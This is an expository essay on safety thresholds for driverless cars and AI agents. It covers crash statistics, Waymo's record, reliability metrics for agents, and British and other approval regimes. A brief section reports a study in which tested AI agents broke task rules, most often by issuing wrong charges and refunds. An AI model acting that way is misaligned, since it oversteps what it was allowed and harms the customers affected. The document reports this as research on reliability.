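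A single death would greatly increase the mileage required. If the best conceivable car kills someone once in 10<sup>15</sup> miles, an example Zhao and colleagues use, the formula for one death requires about 1.6 billion miles. The requirement rises because the method allows for the possibility that a car meeting its target would almost never kill anyone, in which case a death is strong evidence that this car misses the target.

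The record also has to be detailed enough to distinguish between kinds of error. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can overrule a car's planned manoeuvre. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, intervening unnecessarily twice and missing a real danger twice. A log that listed only "four errors" would not show how many dangers the monitor had missed. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

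In practice, companies start small and use each period of safe driving to justify the next expansion. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports that Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and consider it inevitable. Their method limits the risk by predicting only a limited stretch of future driving. The rule of three shows why this helps. After 50,000 miles without an injury crash, a car could still have a rate of 60 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, another 50,000 miles would lead to about three crashes. If the company instead puts hundreds of cars on the road for a total of five million miles, the same rate would lead to 300.

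### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

Waymo publishes the longest record of any driverless fleet, covering 271.3 million rider-only miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. "Rider-only" means the cars had no human driver, and often they had no passengers either.

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it has to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator. For the human benchmark, it uses police records from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and raises the human injury figures to account for them. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

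Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. They had about 180 such crashes in total, while average human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance. The rate of crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle was also 82% lower, at 0.29 per million miles against 1.61. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower.

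Waymo calculates 95% intervals with an exact method for counts of rare events. Its totals give an interval of about 0.58 to 0.78 injury crashes per million miles. The serious-injury rate is based on only three crashes, so its interval is proportionally much wider, at about 0.002 to 0.03. Even the top of that interval is far below the human rate of 0.21. Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for either result.

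The reduction varies a good deal by type of crash. These are the main types of injury crash:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
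| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash, after an earlier one | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, so these include human drivers running into its cars. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes and human drivers would have had 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

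Waymo's record doesn't show how safe its cars are on freeways, because the company has driven few miles on them and limits the comparison to surface streets. None of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software releases, because each release alone would have too few, so the figures are an average of past versions. Waymo says it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths alone. A low crash rate also doesn't rule out faults that haven't yet hurt anyone, such as driving past stopped school buses.

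Empty cars also complicate the comparison, since they have fewer people to injure. Using federal data from several companies, Jang (2026) found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that this explained about 42% of the gap between driverless and human drivers in the share of crashes that injured someone. Jang looked only at what happens once a crash has occurred, not at how often crashes occur, so the 42% doesn't apply to Waymo's overall advantage. Waymo's best answer is the airbag figure, because its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction is just as large as the one for injuries.

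### The insurers' study and the missing mileage

Waymo chose its own benchmark, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the 68% figure from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They used Waymo's mileage but classified the crashes themselves. They read the companies' descriptions of crashes between 2021 and 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that 159 of 736 crashes on public roads at least possibly qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles without a human driver.

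Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. This suggests that many of the rear-end crashes involving Waymo's cars were hard for those cars to prevent.

Fifty million miles were too few to show much about rarer events. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with an uncertainty interval from 0.38 to 3.69. On that evidence, they could have been much safer around cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous. Waymo's later figures largely settle that they are safer, with 9 cyclist injury crashes against the 65 expected of human drivers. In Austin, the crash rate was 3% above the human one, but two crashes in about half a million miles are too few to tell us much.

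The studies agree on a reduction of about 80% in injury crashes, although their human benchmarks differ widely. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark of 3.77. They did not correct for unreported crashes, and they compared Waymo's cars with drivers across whole urban areas, including quieter places outside the cars' territory. They also counted a Waymo injury crash only if they judged that a reasonable person might have reported it to the police, which lowered Waymo's rate as well. The agreement is reassuring, but the benchmark matters a great deal to a new company with a short record, because the rule of three requires 2 million miles without an injury crash at a benchmark of 1.49, compared with 0.8 million at 3.77. A gate should therefore state the benchmark in advance and define an injury crash the same way for the car and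 for humans.

Nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's rivals. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator but not the miles they drive, and IIHS complains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Without the mileage, we can't tell whether ten crashes is a good record. A week after IIHS made that criticism, NHTSA cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in cars with no steering wheel, subject to state and local approval. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that Zoox had supplied no data to support its promises, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

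Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month and place, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. This seems a modest request, since any taxi company already knows how far its cars have driven. They also warn that researchers can't keep reviewing crash descriptions by hand as fleets grow.

Jang's study of crash types compares the share of crashes that fall into each type, which doesn't require mileage. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. But a company whose cars had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so this comparison can help locate a weakness but can't replace a crash rate.

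### Repeating the same task

Software agents such as the benefits program do separate tasks, which makes it possible to test them in a way that no road allows. An assessor can give an agent exactly the same task several times. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it succeeds on all *k* tries is

$$p^k$$

An agent that succeeds on 90% of tries has a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight tries. Developers sometimes report the chance of at least one success in eight tries instead, which for this agent is almost 100%. That figure is useful if someone will pick out the best attempt. A claimant gets only one decision, so the authority needs to know how likely the agent is to be right every time.

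An average success rate isn't enough to show that an agent is reliable. Suppose one agent always decides the same 90% of benefits claims correctly and gets the rest wrong, while another has a 90% chance of being right each time it decides a claim. Both average 90%, but if they decide every claim eight times, the first is right all eight times on 90% of claims and the second on about 43%. The benefits authority can find the claims that the first agent gets wrong and send them to caseworkers. The second agent could refuse a family on Monday and accept them on Tuesday with the same documents.

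Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency as the average over all tasks of

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of tries on which the agent succeeded at a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at each task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The erratic program would score 0.64.

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that the researchers took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided into twelve measures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models did 165 research tasks from a test called GAIA, which involve searching the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from another called τ-bench. Each model tried every task five times under the same conditions, then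 again with reworded instructions, changed data formats and simulated technical faults.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated tries had the same outcome, took similar steps and cost about the same | Outcomes varied for all models, including the newest |
| Robustness | Success after technical faults, format changes and rewording | Most coped with faults and formats, but rewording still caused many to fail |
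| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matched success, and was higher for successes than for failures | The match improved, but on GAIA confidence got no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, and how serious the breaches were | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach |

Over the two years, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and very small ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

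Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average. They also argue that requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable if it worked on its own.

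The study covers only two sets of tasks and ran each model in just one software setup per set, so a company's own agent might do better or worse. Another AI model judged the safety breaches and could have made mistakes. Newer models may also be more consistent. But the results are good evidence that a higher accuracy score doesn't by itself show that an agent is more dependable.

The rule of three applies to these tests as well. If five tries at each of 26 customer service tasks counted as 130 independent tries, an agent with no serious breach in any of them could still have a breach rate of about 2%. But repeats of the same task are not independent, and counting only the 26 different tasks raises the bound to about 12%. A benefits authority that wanted to rule out more than one wrong refusal per 1,000 claims would need about 3,000 varied claims without such an error. It can run the agent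 on old claims, which is far cheaper than driving millions of miles, but someone has to check every decision because a wrong refusal is much easier to miss than a crash.

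## How good must an agent be, and compared with whom?

Suppose a benefits authority has checked enough old claims to know that its program wrongly refuses about one in 1,000. That is better than an average caseworker who wrongly refuses five in 1,000, but worse than an expert who wrongly refuses one in 5,000. To decide whether the program is good enough, the authority has to choose whom to compare it with. Regulators have to make the same choice for robotaxis, and most of the debate has been about cars.

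### One car and five yardsticks

The usual standard is the average human driver, which includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. According to Koopman (2024), driving under the influence accounts for 28% of American road deaths, speeding for 26%, distraction for 9% and drowsiness for 2%. A careful and competent driver avoids all four and is therefore a stricter standard.

A regulator could also compare a new car with the best human or machine available. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) mentions one such rule, GAMAB (a French acronym), which requires a new system to be "globally at least as good" as existing ones. Once one company's robotaxis are much safer than human drivers, its rivals would have to match them.

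The remaining option is to set a limit on the absolute rate of harm. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) used a survey to work out what risk people would accept. Their strictest level, "broadly acceptable", is a hundredth of today's traffic risk, a level Insurance Journal (2018) compares to the risk of rail and commercial air travel. A regulator could not sensibly set the limit at zero. As *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out, developers can reduce the risk on open roads but never remove it, so a law that demanded complete safety could keep the technology off the road.

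Suppose a car causes 6 deaths per billion miles. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives national averages of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the UK. The table compares the car with these averages. The figure for the rival is invented.

| Yardstick | Deaths per billion miles | Result for the car |
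|---|---|---|
| Average American driver | 13.5 | Pass |
| Careful and competent American driver | about 7.5 | Pass |
| Average British driver | 5.2 | Fail |
| Best rival robotaxi | 3 | Fail |
| A hundredth of the average American rate | 0.135 | Fail |

The figure for the careful driver is a rough estimate. Some crashes have more than one cause, so suppose that half of all deaths involve drink, speed, distraction or drowsiness, and that drivers in those states cover a tenth of all miles. The rate for everyone else is then

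$$\frac{13.5 \times 0.5}{0.9} = 7.5$$

If the causes never overlapped, they would account for 65% of deaths. The careful driver's rate would drop to about 5.3, and the car would fail. A regulator who chooses this standard therefore has to say how to calculate it.

The comparison also has to use similar roads and cars. The car would probably have a different death rate on British roads. Even within Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. The average American car is also 12 years old and lacks modern safety features, which can make the software in a new self-driving car look better than it is. Suppose average drivers in average cars have 100 crashes over some distance. In a new car with automatic emergency braking they would have 70, and the software driving the same car has 85. The software crashes less often than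 average drivers in average cars, but it makes the new car more dangerous than it would be with those drivers. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite a 2023 analysis by Goodall, which found that early users of one automation feature crashed about 11% more often with it on than with it off.

### Positive risk balance

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to write ethical rules for the technology. The commission (2017) concluded that the state should license an automated system only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". If the balance is clearly positive, the commission held, risks that nobody can yet remove are no reason to refuse a licence.

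To calculate the balance, an assessor can add up the risk over all the situations in the operating domain:

$$R = \sum_s e_s \, p_s \, c_s$$

For each situation *s*, *e* is how often it arises, *p* is the chance that it leads to a crash and *c* is how much harm the crash would do. The balance is positive if *R* is lower for the machine than for human drivers.

German carmakers in particular have adopted this test, but the commission's rules cover more than the total. They put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations and forbid offsetting one victim against another. The commission did think that programming cars to minimise the number of people hurt could be justifiable if this reduced every road user's risk equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows whom the vaccine will harm. That passage is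 about unavoidable crashes, not licensing, but it is hard to reconcile with approving a car that lowers the total by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

### The argument for early release

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes the best-known argument for a low threshold. Kalra and Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

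Their model estimates road deaths in each year with and without self-driving cars. Users supply the assumptions, such as how fast people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how safe ordinary cars become and how much people travel. In simplified form,

$$\text{lives saved in a year} = M \times s \times (h - a)$$

where *M* is the number of miles people travel, *s* is the share that self-driving cars cover, and *h* and *a* are the death rates per mile of human drivers and self-driving cars.

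RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020. They are 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of miles after 40 years, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, the cars go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, and they cover 80% of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives. According to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the lower threshold saved more lives over the short term in nearly all the conditions Kalra and Groves tried, and over the long term in all of them.

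Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year if they drove every mile. By the simplified formula, cars that are 10% safer and cover 5% of the miles would save 200 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of the miles would save 28,800. Because the early cars save few lives themselves, early release helps mainly by bringing forward the years in which very safe cars are common.

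The argument therefore depends on the cars improving. If they stayed only 10% safer, they would save 3,200 lives a year even if they drove 80% of miles. RAND expects improvement because machine-learning software learns from varied experience, so more cars on more roads should learn faster. This is plausible, but it is an input to the model, which does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, as Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. Agreement across 500 scenarios shows that the result holds over a wide range of assumptions, but the real future may lie outside that range.

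Waymo's record gives some idea of how realistic the scenarios were. By mid-2026 its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, without anyone first selling the public millions of cars that were barely better than human drivers. The record covers city streets in mild weather, which are easier to drive than American roads as a whole, and the figure is for injury crashes, not deaths. Even so, it suggests that a much safer car need not take until 2040. Waymo learned on public roads, first with safety drivers and then with small fleets, so its experience supports early use on a limited scale more than early mass release.

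The other assumption is that early crashes won't turn the public against the cars. Delaying the whole programme by a year loses about as many lives as starting a year earlier saves, so early release would backfire if a crash set adoption back by more years than the release had gained. There is some evidence for this worry. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites American Automobile Association polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after deaths involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. Cruise suspended its operations after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, but its rival Waymo kept going and has grown a great deal since, so one company's crash doesn't necessarily stop the industry.

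Kalra acknowledged that a backlash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was a co-founder of the self-driving company Nuro when the report came out. The report's arithmetic is easy to check, so its assumptions deserve more scrutiny than the family connection.

### Koopman's reply

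Koopman and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, accept that a self-driving car should have a positive risk balance but argue that this is not enough. One of their reasons is that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk. Over ten billion miles, average American drivers cause 135 deaths and the car in the table causes 60. If, to use invented figures, pedestrians made up 25 of the 135 deaths and 35 of the 60, the car would cut total deaths by more than half but kill 40% more pedestrians. Some of the risk would have moved from its passengers to people who never chose to ride in it. In their more extreme example, a car halves total deaths, but everyone it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. A benefits program that makes fewer mistakes overall but more about one group of claimants raises a similar problem.

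A utilitarian could object that the car still saves 75 lives, so refusing it would lead to more deaths than it prevents. This objection is serious if the only choice is between this car and none. But the maker can usually also fix the fault or keep the car away from places with many pedestrians, and a regulator who looked only at the total would have no reason to insist on either.

However, a strict rule that no group may be worse off would be hard to apply. An assessor who checks enough small groups will find one that looks worse off by chance, which is probably what happened with cyclists in the insurers' study of Waymo. A workable rule would name groups such as pedestrians, cyclists and children in advance, and require more evidence when a result is unclear.

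Koopman and Widen also object to machines that drive negligently. If a robotaxi runs a red light and kills someone on a crossing, the company shouldn't be able to defend itself by pointing out that its fleet has saved lives elsewhere. Courts judge human drivers on what they did in each case, and someone who has saved 1,000 people doesn't earn "one free homicide". This argument is persuasive about liability, but it is less clear that a whole fleet should lose its permission to drive after one negligent crash, since a court can hold the company responsible while much safer cars stay on the road. A repeated fault is different, because the maker can correct it. Tesla, for example, had to recall cars that rolled through stop signs.

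An autonomous vehicle should also avoid crashes for which it would not be blamed. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that brakes so unexpectedly that other drivers run into it twice as often as they run into human drivers. The law might blame the driver behind every time, but people would still get hurt. Koopman and Widen want the car to do better than human drivers on both the crashes it causes and crashes overall. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* also proposes counting incidents that injured nobody, such as blocking a fire engine or driving past a stopped school bus.

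Koopman and Widen's remaining objection is that nobody knows the risk balance when the decision has to be made. This is a particular problem for RAND's lower threshold because, by Kalra and Paddock's formula, a car that causes 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would have to drive about 51 billion miles to have a good chance of proving it. A regulator who adopted the 10% rule would in practice rely on predictions from simulation and less serious crashes, and a faulty software update could make those predictions wrong for the whole fleet at once. Koopman and Widen therefore want makers to follow the industry's own safety standards, which require them to look for such hazards before release.

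### How much safer do people want machines to be?

In surveys, people ask for far more than a 10% improvement. For *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent surveyed about 1,050 people in South Korea and China. One group rated how acceptable various levels of risk from human-driven cars were, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Another group did the same for self-driving cars. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the level of risk that a given share of people would accept.

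Half of the Koreans would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven cars, but only 0.22 from self-driving cars. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, people wanted self-driving cars to be this many times as safe:

| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The Chinese answers come from the earlier survey that produced the "broadly acceptable" level, so the two studies are not independent. The answers also can't serve as absolute limits. The Koreans surveyed were using the roads when South Korea's actual death rate was 8.5 per 100,000, more than eight times what half of them said they would accept from human drivers.

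Shariff and colleagues ran three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. This may be partly because people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and someone who believes that would see little to gain from a car that is 10% safer than average.

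The third study tested whether correcting this belief would lower people's demands. People wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Some respondents first learned that most people overrate themselves. They lowered their opinion of their own driving and asked less of human drivers, but the change in what they asked of machines was too small to distinguish from chance. Distrust of machines seems to matter separately. When Peng Liu and colleagues told Chinese students that a self-driving taxi was exactly as safe as the average driver, the students still trusted it less than a human taxi driver.

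These were hypothetical questions, and Shariff and colleagues note that passengers often relax quickly once they are in the car. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) adds that researchers mostly ask people how risky they find the machine, and seldom how risky they find the human drivers around them. The surveys are more useful for predicting a backlash than for setting a threshold, because a demand that comes partly from overconfidence is a weak reason to keep a safer car off the road. However, people who distrust the car have to share the street with it even if they never ride in it, so a regulator has some reason to ask that it be clearly safer than the average driver.

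### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

British law sets a stricter standard for self-driving vehicles than the safety of the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The UN rules use a similar standard.

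The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier consulted on three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

The government's draft statement of June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard as equal to that of a careful and competent driver, not higher. The government argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond the international rules would delay the safety benefits. Some respondents to an earlier consultation considered this unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk. In workshops, members of the public gave the standard moderate support, and supported it more once they understood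 that it was higher than the average driver's.

Most of the draft's ten principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. One is that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which meets part of Koopman's objection, though people could still disagree about what is disproportionate. Another is that any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so Waymo's comparison with average American drivers would not be enough.

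The draft sets no numerical target. British fleets are too small to show statistically whether they meet one, police records are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures arrive only after approval. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the entry test. But the government assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers, and a machine's good performance in a driving test is weak evidence of that. The transport secretary will have to report each year on how the vehicles perform. If those reports state what crash rate a careful driver would have had, they could show whether the assumption holds; without that figure, they can't.

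"Careful and competent" is also rather vague. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority uses a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology industry body techUK supports the British standard but asks for more guidance. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that asking vehicles to "be considerate around" vulnerable people sounds weaker than the standard.

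The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the government planned to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). In October techUK reported that the transport department still had to analyse the responses. So although the two aims are already in the Act, the principles officials will use to judge a vehicle are still a draft.

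### Severity, irreversibility and scale

An error rate that is acceptable for a minor mistake may be far too high for a serious one, especially if nobody can undo it. One way to set the limit is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{L}{c \times u}$$

Here *L* is the average lasting harm the authority will accept per decision, *c* is the harm from one error, and *u* is the share of errors that nobody corrects in time.

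Suppose the benefits authority will accept one uncorrected late payment in every 50 claims, and judges a wrongful refusal of housing support to be 50 times as harmful. If nobody can reverse a refusal before the family loses its home, the limit is one wrongful refusal in every 2,500 claims. If quick appeals reverse four out of five wrongful refusals in time, the limit rises to one in 500. A program that wrongly refuses one claim in 1,000 would therefore be acceptable only with quick appeals. Because many people never appeal, the authority should base the limit on the share of wrongful refusals that it actually reverses in time.

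The more claims a program handles, the more damage a single fault in it, or a mistaken decision to approve its use, can do. A caseworker who misreads a rule gets only their own claims wrong. If a program handles 5,000 claims a day, and a faulty update makes it decide 2% of them wrongly, it will make 3,000 wrong decisions if nobody notices for 30 days. Volume alone doesn't require a lower error rate, though, because caseworkers would also make more mistakes on more claims. If the program's error rate is lower than theirs, it reduces harm at any volume.

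As an agent's work expands, the authority should therefore demand more confidence that the error rate is below the limit. It should also cap the number of people one fault could harm before someone stops it. If the authority tried each update on 5% of claims for the first month, the same fault would produce 150 wrong decisions.

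## How do companies and regulators approve driverless vehicles?

Trying an update on a few claims first is a simple form of staged release, in which an agent gains autonomy in steps, each depending on the results of the last. Companies and regulators approve driverless vehicles in a similar way, but they disagree about what a vehicle must demonstrate at each step and who should judge whether it has.

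### Approval modelled on drug trials

Regulators normally approve cars and drivers separately. A car has to meet performance standards, such as stopping within a set distance, and a driver has to pass a test. A driverless vehicle needs approval as both. London and Danks argue in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that neither existing method is suitable.

London and Danks argue that a performance standard for brakes or cruise control can specify the test conditions because someone else later ensures that the part is used in those conditions. With cruise control, for example, the driver decides whether the road is suitable for a steady speed. An autonomous car has to make that decision itself. It may be approaching roadworks, a funeral procession or a street party, and it must recognise which before it can choose what to do. Since nobody can list every such context in advance, they doubt that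 a pass/fail standard for recognising contexts is possible.

This argument goes a little too far. A regulator can write a pass/fail test for roadworks and funeral processions, and a car that fails it should not be on the road. But the test can't cover situations nobody thought of, so the argument is a good reason to keep monitoring a car after it passes.

London and Danks, both philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, see the same problem with new medicines. Doctors often don't know exactly why a drug works or which patients will react badly to it, so regulators have companies test it in stages and continue to monitor it after approval. The equivalent for vehicles would have three stages:

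1. In early-phase testing, developers use simulation and closed tracks to find out where the vehicle works and where it starts to fail.
2. In transitional testing, they take it onto real roads under close monitoring. They begin in easy conditions and then deliberately seek out harder ones.
3. In confirmatory testing, the vehicle does its intended job, at first with trained engineers who log every intervention. The aim is to measure its reliability and check that it recognises the contexts it meets.

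A company could not pass the second stage just by driving many miles. London and Danks consider a claim such as two million miles without an accident relatively uninformative, because it doesn't show what the car encountered.

London and Danks also want regulators to approve the vehicle, its software and the assumptions about where it will operate as one "ensemble". A change to any of these calls for a new evaluation. Suppose a delivery truck is built to run between an airport and a few depots on controlled roads. If the company then sends it to any address in the city, the truck will meet far more varied situations and will need a new evaluation, even if its software hasn't changed.

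All this would take a powerful regulator, like the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator could keep a vehicle off the market until the evidence met a benchmark, order changes to vehicles it had already approved, and compel companies to share their data confidentially. Because it would see every company's failures, it could also build shared simulations and tests that no company would have reason to give its rivals.

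One objection is that patients in a drug trial agree to take part, while pedestrians near a driverless car do not. London and Danks accept that this is an ethical problem, but reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable and that it's better to have an authority that can stop the experiment if it goes badly. This is a good reason to have such an authority, but pedestrians would still be part of an experiment they hadn't agreed to.

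The comparison also has a practical weakness, because a car's software may change many times a year after approval, while a drug's active ingredient stays the same. Nobody could repeat three stages of testing for every release, so a regulator would need to decide which changes are large enough to send a vehicle back to an earlier stage.

### Licences that widen with the evidence

The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the American government, proposed a more gradual scheme for military systems in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016). An autonomous system would get a licence for particular missions in particular environments, and the licence would widen as evidence accumulated. The paper compares this to human licensing, where a permit to drive a car doesn't cover a bus or a motorcycle.

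One example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight path. High winds push it off course and make it worse at estimating its own speed, which is dangerous near trees and buildings. The drone might therefore first get a licence for light winds over flat ground, and later could get licences for strong winds over flat ground and for light winds among obstacles. It would have to pass further tests before it was allowed to fly in strong winds among obstacles.

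The last step is necessary because two conditions that are safe separately may be dangerous together. This makes licensing laborious. With four conditions that are each present or absent, such as wind, obstacles, rain and darkness, there are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations, and with ten there are 1,024. No assessor could test them all thoroughly, so the developers would have to use the design to argue which conditions affect each other. Tate and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have few concrete methods for building such arguments, or for combining licences for separate parts into a licence for the whole system.

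To collect evidence, developers would use what software testers call an oracle, a way of scoring what the system does against an independent standard. An oracle can be a human expert or a program, and it can score an action without identifying the best one. For example, it is hard to choose a good route across rough ground but easy to see that a vehicle that got stuck did badly.

Engineers may also build an oracle into the system so that it can correct itself. Tate and colleagues warn that this built-in check needs its own check. On the Boeing 787, a test for misaligned packets of transponder data became part of the software that handled them. Nobody set a standard for this routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

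A licence of this kind can also lapse. If the developers change the requirements, they may undermine the evidence behind licences they already hold, and then have to relicense the system as well as redesign it. A system that keeps learning in use would need periodic recertification, and its testing might never end.

The defence department still faces much the same difficulties. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing repeatedly and pooling evidence from across a system's development, but it warns that black-box AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

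### Waymo's twelve criteria

Before any major change to its service, Waymo decides internally whether the new version of its driving system is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, such changes include safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new types of vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria the company uses. The criteria fall into three rough groups.

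| Group | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have dealt with the serious ones |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm would follow |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement |
| Driving | Collision avoidance | Performance in emergencies that others cause, compared with a reference driver |
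| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with a human benchmark |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars that staff have to recover |
| | Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of compliance on the road |
| | Vulnerable road users | Everything known about how the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
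| | High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often staff still discover new ones |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with each bug, judged by the worst plausible outcome |
| | Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" on time |
| | Field safety | Whether monitoring catches new dangers in service, and staff act on them |

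The 13,000 scenarios that Waymo runs against its reference driver provide evidence for only part of the decision. Several criteria concern the work of the staff more than the behaviour of the car. This is sensible because a company that leaves known faults open for months is risky even if its cars have not yet hit anyone. The high-severity criterion also partly addresses incomplete scenario lists, because it tracks how often staff discover new kinds of dangerous situation.

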